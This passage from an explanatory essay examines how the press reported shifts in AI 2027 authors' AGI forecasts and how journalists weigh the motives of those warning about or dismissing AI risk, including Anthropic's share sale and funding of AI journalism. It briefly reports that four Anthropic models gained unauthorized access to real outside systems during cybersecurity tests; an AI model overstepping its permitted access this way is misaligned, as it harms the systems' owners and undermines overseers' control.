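The authors disagreed about whether all this would start in 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style, announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The post explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members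 of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly.

Readers of the announcement could therefore have learned in April 2025 that the year in the title was not the authors' median. The scenario's website did not explain this until 22 November 2025, when the authors added a note to its introduction saying that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were somewhat later.

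### The end of the world in April 2027

The January stories followed a new forecasting model that Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, released at the end of December. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". In late January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* accused the Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Independent, Inc and the Washington Post of substantial errors.

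One complaint was that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) is the clearest case. It opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, humanity is wiped out in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030. Inc also wrote that he now "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity", which implied that he had previously claimed to know.

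Other outlets also highlighted this supposed change. The new model forecasts what AI will be able to do, such as write software without help, so it would not include a date for extinction whatever its authors feared. But The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* pointed out that the model included no date for AI dominating mankind, and TechCentral.ie wrote that the revision "sidelines speculation" about when extinction might happen. TechCentral.ie also put the extinction in the original scenario in the mid-2030s, several years later than the scenario did.

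The project is right that it had expressed its uncertainty, but it should have expected readers to remember the year in a title like *AI 2027*. Readers can also easily mistake a specific story for a confident one. Lifland said on the podcast that the team had included a second ending partly because a single ending might make them look more certain than they were. The second ending did little to show uncertainty about the date, since the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 in both.

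### The most likely year and the median

The second alleged error is harder to spot. The project said that four of the outlets had compared an old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a newer figure that wasn't a mode. The two figures can differ by several years even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

Suppose a researcher gives these chances for the arrival of AGI, with the remaining 34% spread thinly over later years:

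| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| 2031 | 8% | 66% |

A forecaster's mode might be 2027, the year she considers most likely, and her median 2030, the year her running total of probability passes 50%. If she tells one reporter in April that 2027 is the most likely year, and tells another the following January that her median is 2030, the second reporter may write that she has delayed her forecast by three years, even though it hasn't changed.

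Forecasts of AGI tend to be lopsided, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take decades. The long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

Confusing the most likely year with the median can also hide a change. Suppose our researcher becomes more doubtful, cuts each of the five chances by a quarter, and spreads the difference over the rest of the 2030s and the 2040s. Her chance for 2027 falls to 15%, but it is still her most likely year. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 falls to 49.5%, so her median moves to 2032. A reporter who asked only for the most likely year would write that her forecast hadn't changed.

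According to the AI Futures Project, the Washington Post compared the old mode with a median that Kokotajlo gave on X in November 2025. He wrote there that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 at publication and had since become "a bit longer still". His own estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

The Independent quoted the same post and correctly described 2027 as the "most likely year". It then reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. These figures are inconsistent, because by its own account the scenario had superintelligence arriving later in 2027, which would make 2034 a delay of about seven years. Three years is the difference between 2027, which is a mode, and Kokotajlo's 2030, which is a median.

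eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) lost the distinction while trying to be fair to him. It explained that 2027 had been "only a central estimate" at publication and not a certainty. A central estimate normally means something like a median, and Kokotajlo had just written that the team's timelines were longer than that. The article also described the revision as "backpedaling", though it told readers about the more hopeful ending and about his insistence that the scenario wasn't a prophecy.

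The project called this comparison wrong but admitted the mistake was easy to make. It described the comparison as "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. To compare one median with another, a reporter would have had to find the 2028 median in Alexander's blog post or in Kokotajlo's scattered remarks online.

### Whose 2034?

The third alleged error concerned the new model's website, where visitors can change the assumptions and see how the predicted dates move. When the site opened, it displayed the dates produced by Lifland's assumptions. The project said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had all implied that these dates were Kokotajlo's.

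In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and his colleague Lifland's was January 2035. (The project counts AI as AGI when it is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than many people use.) The 2034 date that the press attributed to Kokotajlo is much closer to Lifland's median than to his own.

The project pointed out that it had explained at the top left of the page whose assumptions these were. It still changed the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles came out, which suggests it understood how a visitor could mistake the dates for his, since he was the famous author and the site displayed one set of dates.

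Even as a report of Lifland's opinion, the displayed date would have been slightly off. The site calculated it by setting every assumption to its median, which can give a very different result from the median of all possible results. Suppose superintelligence requires two consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 10. The median for each step is 2 years, so the site's method gives a total of 4 years. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take 2 years (0.6 × 0.6). There is a 48% chance that exactly one takes 10 years, for a total of 12, so the true median is 12 years.

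Lifland also adjusted the model's output to reach his all-things-considered estimate. He dated the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's output, and AGI about a year and a half earlier because he thought the model left out some ways AI would speed up its own development. The seven-year delay therefore came from subtracting Kokotajlo's most likely year from the unadjusted output of a model that used someone else's assumptions.

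The newspapers were right about the direction of the change. From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. FutureSearch, the forecasting group that had been the most cautious contributor to the original coding forecasts, wrote that the others had drifted towards its date of 2032. But more than half of Kokotajlo's change had happened by August 2025, when he gave the end of 2029 as his median. The newspapers covered the change five months later, when there was a new model to report.

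### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

Lifland included a history of both men's forecasts in the correction. The table gives the main entries for Kokotajlo.

| When he gave it | Median | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines as intelligent as people |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Machines as intelligent as people |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Not specified |
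| December 2022 | 2027 | Not specified |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Not specified |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |

The early figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machines by 2040, which Lifland guessed "maybe means something like 2070" as a median. The forecasts also use different milestones, such as AGI and a point of no return, which could come before or after AGI.

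Kokotajlo's largest change came between 2018 and the end of 2022, when his median moved about four decades earlier. The delay that made headlines in January 2026 reversed roughly four years of that. Nearly all the movement in his forecasts had been toward earlier dates, and most of it happened before he was well known, so someone who knew him only from those headlines would wrongly think his dates keep getting later.

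He has said publicly that he lengthened his forecast in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about what AI would still lack once it had mastered the existing tests. He added that a slowdown in one kind of training had probably shaped his intuitions. The January stories tended instead to explain the delay by citing general doubts about AI from experts who had their own reasons for them. eWeek, for instance, paired the delay with a discussion of "jagged intelligence", AI's tendency to do well at some hard tasks and badly at easy ones.

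### The date moves back

The lengthening did not last long. On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

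Two of the reasons concern METR's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, which raises its growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold. He also cut the horizon he thought full coding automation would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. By simple extrapolation, that second change brings full automation forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. His actual model is more complicated, but the calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on one uncertain assumption.

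In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that they were somewhat more confident because they had better methods. They now also estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers and how AI companies' revenue grew with their models' abilities.

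The April revision moved the coding date about a year and a half earlier in three months, a faster change than the delay that newspapers had reported, but it seems to have attracted far less attention. At least five large outlets and then the trade press covered the delay, while the main accounts of the April and August changes are the forecasters' own blog posts. This comparison is rough without a systematic count of articles, but the delay was still being reported in the autumn. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported on a small AI news site, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034. Neither date was his median at the time in question, and he had since shortened his forecasts twice.

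Voss's version is also more wrong than the Independent's. The newspaper had called 2027 the most likely year. Nine months later, Voss called it a median, so a reader could not tell from Voss's article that the two dates were different kinds of estimate.

The delay could get more coverage even if reporters had no wish to make AI look less dangerous. People expect a man known for alarming forecasts to say that things are going faster, so they are surprised when he says that things are going more slowly. The January revision also came with a model that anyone could try, while the April one was about a milestone that takes a sentence to define.

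### November 2026

The next shortening was dramatic enough to spread beyond a blog. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and estimated that an index of Anthropic's models' test scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was now responsible for around 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

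In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, in their demanding sense, would arrive before 2028.

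These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Until August, the team had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, so the older dates are harder to compare with the new ones. A forecaster who expects a treaty, and then agrees to leave treaties out of her forecast, will give an earlier date even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

The update's full title is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Ten months earlier, the same group had objected to newspapers that made it sound confident about 2027. "Looks like" expresses a little uncertainty, but the text is much more careful than the title, just as the January articles were often more careful than their headlines.

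Some coverage kept more of the uncertainty. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") reported the condition about a slowdown and gave METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9. It also warned that the 80% was a subjective guess and that other assumptions produced values from 1.1 to 2.9. Its headline was about a man taking back his words, but the article gave readers a fair idea of how solid the evidence was.

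A week later, the military news site Defense One reported in a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). "As soon as" describes the early edge of a forecast. It is compatible with a median of 2028 or of 2040, and anyone who gives next year even a small chance could agree with it. The date that spread furthest in January was a late one, 2034, and readers who compare it with "as soon as next year" will see a swing of seven years in ten months. In January, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was December 2030, so it can't have moved earlier by more than about four years in that time.

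Friendly interviewers also simplify forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. He first wrote that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later he wrote that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The second statement leaves out the extra year that the first allows and the substantial chance that superintelligence won't arrive before 2029.

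The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts pointed in the right direction but worried that people would get carried away. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also listed six things people might mean by a timeline, from AI with particular abilities to everyone being dead, so readers have to guess which one is meant when a report gives only a year.

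### A chance instead of a year

Kokotajlo and Erdil found that they agreed more than Patel had expected. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which sounds very different from Kokotajlo's. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would overtake human experts through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. The two questions aren't identical, but the disagreement looks smaller on the second, and both men thought a 20% chance was enough to require a serious plan.

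Some forecasters give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, rather than a single predicted year. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research reported raising the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. This format gives no mode or median for readers to confuse, and it shows that the researcher still thinks full automation probably won't happen by then. But it would be hard to fit into a headline, and the researcher warned that the guesses were unstable.

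A forecast is least informative when it gives a date without a probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tried to work out how likely the company thought this was. "Expect" suggested more than 50%, but elsewhere the company and its chief executive had used words such as "could", which might mean 25%. Redwood assumed about 50% for the sake of argument and gave its own estimate of 6%. If such AI hasn't appeared by mid-2027, Anthropic will have made a serious mistake if it meant 95%, but a much smaller one if it meant 50%, and a journalist who reports only that the date has passed won't be able to tell readers which it was.

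### How people read a revision

In *Forecasting forecasts* (2015), the psychologists Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen told people how an expert's estimate of the chance of some event had changed. People tended to expect the next estimate to move further in the same direction, which Hohle and Teigen called the trend effect.

In theory, readers shouldn't use the direction of a forecaster's last revision to predict the next one. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month already has a reason to raise it today. If she has used all her evidence, new information may move the estimate either way. On this view, somebody who read in January 2026 that AGI had been "pushed back" had no reason to expect another delay.

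Kokotajlo's record does not match the theory neatly. In the table, his median moved earlier four times in a row up to December 2022, then later four times in a row up to January 2026. He then shortened his forecasts three times that year. Only two of the ten changes that could have reversed the previous one did so, whereas about five would be expected if the direction were random. The sample is tiny and the milestones differ, but the pattern fits Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the November revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously".

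A reader who always expected the latest trend in Kokotajlo's timeline to continue would usually have been right, but would have been wrong at the two turning points. One of them came just after the delay was most widely publicized.

People may also trust a forecaster less for changing the forecast at all. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn had people make decisions using successive weather forecasts, some of which changed as the day approached and some of which turned out to be wrong. Changes lowered trust, but errors lowered it more. A forecaster who sticks to an outdated prediction to look consistent may therefore lose more trust than one who corrects it.

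This may not apply to AI. People who use weather forecasts soon find out whether it snowed, so they can forgive a change that made the forecast better. Nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive, so readers have little to judge Kokotajlo by except how often he has revised his timeline.

They could look at his shorter-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. They were grading their own work, but by this measure the scenario was only moderately too fast.

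Most other forecasters had erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades on 12 February 2026, a few weeks after the stories about the delay, so readers of those stories learned that the date had moved before they could learn how accurate the scenario had been so far.

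## How the press treats the motives of those who warn and those who dismiss

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe against the outcome, so readers often judge the forecaster instead, and journalists help by suggesting what the forecaster has to gain. The usual charge against people in the industry who warn is that fear helps sell their product, because software that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The German headline *Das Spiel mit der Angst* ("Playing with fear", 2026) called Anthropic's warnings above all clever marketing. After Coxon's resignation, Axios found that people widely saw Evan Hubinger's supporting post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Those explanations can't both be right, since a gaffe would have hurt the sale and marketing would have helped it.

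Other critics suspect that warnings are a way to get rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a start-up can't. In one version, which Fortune (2025) attributed to figures such as Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said that being called a "doomer" made him very angry. He also said his father's death had made him want AI's benefits quickly. That may well explain why he cares, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

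Huang has also suggested that some talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity companies, as Scribner reported. That motive fits companies that sell protection against AI attacks, but it doesn't explain why Hinton, who sells none, talks about extinction.

People who dismiss the danger are also accused of profiting from doing so. A pause in AI development, for example, would presumably reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Amodei has made a similar accusation against his own industry. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

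Reporters don't always apply the same test to both sides. Scribner reported Huang's suspicion about the cybersecurity industry and added a "reality check" on Hinton's estimate. He identified Huang as Nvidia's chief executive but didn't say what Nvidia would lose if the warnings led governments to slow AI down. Many Axios readers could work that out, but the same is true of the security companies' motives.

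### Amodei's warnings and the share sale

Amodei was warning about catastrophe well before Anthropic went public. In September 2025, an interviewer at an Axios conference asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He gave the number because a journalist asked for it, which suggests he had not planned it as a slogan.

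He sought publicity more deliberately for his 38-page essay of January 2026, which he gave to Axios before publication. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced him as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business". That description was excellent advertising for Anthropic, but the reporters chose the words. Journalists often explain why a speaker matters by describing how impressive the speaker's product is, so a story about a warning can promote a company whatever the speaker intended.

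By June, reporters had begun to compare the warnings with the company's plans. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within the same fortnight both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public for the first time (an IPO). A company may sincerely want a slowdown that binds all its competitors and still refuse to slow down alone, so these actions don't prove hypocrisy, though readers could reasonably suspect it. To find out whether Anthropic means it, a reporter would have to ask what agreement it would sign and what it would do if nobody else signed.

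Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the "wildest IPO risk factors in history" and compared the length of the risk factors section, about 69,800 words, with the 15,600 in Meta's filing. The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic's section also covers computing contracts, debt and the loss of large customers.

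The Associated Press gave a plainer account in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), which began by explaining that any company selling shares on Wall Street has to disclose what could go wrong. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a serious risk if that risk comes true, so its lawyers have reason to include even remote ones. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of marketing, or of unusual honesty, than the same warning in a speech.

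Ortutay acknowledged the commercial motive. She wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Her claim is more precise and milder than the German headline's, since a company can advertise safety without exaggerating the danger.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, wrote that the warnings were unsurprising, since Amodei and his staff had said similar things in public. This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger for the share sale. It doesn't rule out marketing as a motive, because the company had customers and private investors to impress long before the sale.

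Mills raised a different concern about the company's finances, that pressure from shareholders to build better models than its competitors could push Anthropic to neglect safety. The sale would then have given Anthropic a reason to do too little about the danger of AI, as well as the reason to exaggerate it that the marketing account describes. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can talk about risk in public and cut corners in private.

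### "Doomer Dario"

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% higher that day.

The next day, Channel 4 News in Britain published Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Kennedy wrote that if the AI bubble burst, investors couldn't say that "Doomer Dario" hadn't warned them. But the warnings she listed were about biological weapons and superintelligence wiping out humanity, and someone worried about extinction hasn't thereby told anyone that a share is overpriced. (The prospectus did contain ordinary financial warnings, which she could have used instead.)

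She also called his forecasts "astonishing admissions", although Amodei had volunteered them for years. The word implies that he would have preferred to hide them, which may make them sound more credible than they are. The nickname, by contrast, encourages readers to discount his warning as a quirk of his personality.

Amodei's remarks surprised Kennedy because he headed a company that had yet to make a net profit and had committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. She assumed that warnings would put investors off, and did not accuse him of marketing. She quoted Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT fellow, who compared the rush for shares to "the last plane out of Saigon". On his account, buyers were nervous about AI and wanted to make money before things got worse. If he is right, fear may have helped sell the shares, though he was speaking partly in jest and offered no evidence about what buyers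 thought.

Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic was at least warning of the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for continuing to build AI in case China gets there first. He asked whether a worried person should join the most safety-conscious company and hope it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Hinton judged Anthropic's warning separately from its reason for building AI, which journalists writing about motives often fail to do.

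Kennedy noted that people also call Hinton a doomer, but asked "why wouldn't you listen" to a man who had spent his life on the science. Amodei is also a scientist by training, but he was given the nickname without a similar defense. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) introduced the September warnings without such labels, as part of a long debate over whether AI could escape human control and whether companies were doing enough to prevent it. This lets readers ask about Anthropic's conduct without first judging Amodei's character.

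### What a motive can show

A motive is a reason to check a claim, and it can make the claim weaker evidence. It can't show that the claim is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, and then hears a warning from an executive. She thinks the executive would be 90% likely to give it if the danger were real, and 60% likely to give it for publicity if it weren't. Her belief should rise to

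(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of danger should raise her estimate to 50% if she hears a warning from a professor who has nothing to gain and would give it only 10% of the time if there were no danger. If the warning comes from an executive who would give it whether or not there was danger, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if she thinks executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger.

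The calculation works the same way for denials. Suppose a chip seller would certainly dismiss the danger if it were imaginary, and would be 90% likely to dismiss it even if it were real. Hearing the dismissal should lower a reader's belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 9%. She learns little from either the executive's warning or the chip seller's dismissal, and would do better to look at their arguments.

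Reporters can also check some of what companies say, whatever the motive. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Outside investigators could examine the records of those tests, and the owners of the systems could say what happened. Reporters can't check the chance of extinction this way, which is probably why arguments about it turn to motives so quickly.

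One prediction of the marketing account is that a warning should help the company that gives it. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described Hubinger's post as potentially complicating the share sale, which would make the post poor marketing. The sale then succeeded, but that doesn't show whether the warnings helped, since investors may have bought because of them, in spite of them, or without thinking about them.

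Another prediction is that academics with no company to promote will worry less than executives do. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't fit this well. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Bengio has urged safety-minded researchers to quit the leading companies, which is hard to explain as promotion. Academics do have other incentives. A frightening forecast brings invitations and attention, and Bengio's non-profit needs donors. But a reassuring expert could also attract invitations, attention and donors, and Hinton was famous before he became worried about AI.

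If the account is right, we should also expect staff to grow quieter about the danger once they no longer profit from the company. Those who resign with a warning become more outspoken instead, sometimes at a financial cost. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he believed what he said, though sincere people can still be wrong about AI.

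Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before its shares began trading. Readers could judge his sincerity better from what he gave up by leaving then than from the size of his audience. Lichtenberg compared the departures of safety-minded employees by how many people viewed their posts, but did not report what any of them lost by leaving.

Some moves go the other way. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. That same week he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. A cynic could call the warning publicity for his new company, and an admirer could say he went where he could do most to prevent such a loss of control. The appointment alone fits both explanations, so a better test would be whether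 he ever votes to delay a profitable model.

The charge that people dismiss the danger out of self-interest is also hard to apply to Yann LeCun, who has kept dismissing it since he left Meta. Critics can point out that he then founded an AI company. But if a salary, a grant, fame and a grudge all count as motives, critics can find one for anybody, and the theory no longer predicts who will warn of the danger.

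The British politician Darren Jones tried to avoid the question. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his letter to the UN secretary-general and others, in which he described views ranging from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." He is right that governments have work to do in both cases, but while they may need the treaty on superintelligence that he proposed if the warnings are true, protecting investors from misleading claims would be more useful if the warnings are hype.

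### Who pays for the coverage

News organizations have their own motive, because frightening stories attract readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls a Guardian journalist saying in 2023 that the newspaper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best cases.

Weiss-Blatt mainly complains that reporters quote warnings without explaining who funds them. She traces many of the organizations that warn about extinction to a few very rich donors and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who funded it. These are good questions, and they would be equally useful in a story about Huang. But she also writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" to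 the people spreading them, which assumes they are acting in bad faith, and a list of donors can't establish that.

The same donors pay for some of the journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains reporters and pays them while they work in newsrooms. In late 2025 one of its fellows at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI privately complained to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. The complaint did not dispute the story's accuracy. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

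Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, who would not discuss them on the record, said fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani agreed that the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

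The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* went further and said the donors were paying for stories that amplified their own fears. Its review found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects. But the examples include deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy that data centers use. Many reporters without a fellowship cover these subjects too, and people who think extinction is a distraction want more such stories. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review can't show that the money changed what they wrote.

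It did find a subtler influence. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Even if Tarbell never suggests a story, it can help keep an AI reporter employed while other reporters lose their jobs. Crosson's assurance about editorial independence doesn't cover this, the choice of fellows, or the three months of training they receive before their placements.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, shows that Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6%. NBC needed to make its disclosure because the institute appeared in the story, but Coefficient Giving would have far more influence if any donor wanted to use it. Coefficient Giving's communications director told Tani that the foundation has no involvement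 in coverage decisions. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that the foundation is its main funder and that funders neither choose nor review its stories.

AI companies also fund newsrooms. The table compares some grants announced in 2026, as reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Editor and Publisher), *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

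| Funder | Recipient | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell | NPR's AI podcast *Machine Gods* | $480,000 | None |
| Tarbell | NPR's Power and Influence desk | $250,000 | None |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, for local news | $5 million | $3 million |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships | $5 million | $5 million |

The *Machine Gods* grant was the first from a $10 million fund that Tarbell plans to give out by the end of 2027. The grant to the Power and Influence desk was separate. Both pay for reporting on AI itself, so the risk of bias is easy to see. OpenAI's money mostly helps newsrooms to use AI or to survive, and the company's Tom Rubin told Axios that the partnerships show "the technology can benefit society". An editor who depends on OpenAI's money might hesitate over a damaging story about the company, but nobody has shown that this has happened.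 Nor have critics shown that Tarbell slants its fellows' stories.

The Pulitzer Center, which funds investigations of AI's present effects, blames the AI industry for stories that the Examiner blames on the industry's critics. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives". Readers can therefore attribute the same story about extinction to donors who want to restrain AI companies or to the companies themselves, depending on whom they already distrust.

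Public broadcasters faced this problem before AI. According to the journalism review CJR, the station WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation to remove any impression that the foundation had influenced its reporting. The gift had paid for a series that first aired less than three months earlier. Under PBS's guidelines, producers were supposed to avoid even the appearance of such influence. Newsrooms that followed these guidelines strictly would refuse money from both Tarbell and OpenAI, and many would then have fewer reporters.

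Companies spend much more on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides of the argument about regulation. Viewers can at least tell that a campaign advertisement is trying to persuade them, but NBC did not at first tell readers that a group in the story had helped to pay the reporter.

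## What coverage does to public beliefs about AI danger and timelines

The people who pay for reporting on AI risk and the people who complain about it both assume that such stories change what the public believes. A few researchers have tested this by showing people the stories, and pollsters have repeated some questions about AI often enough to reveal trends. But a story such as the one about Jacob Coxon's resignation could affect a reader in several ways. It might change:

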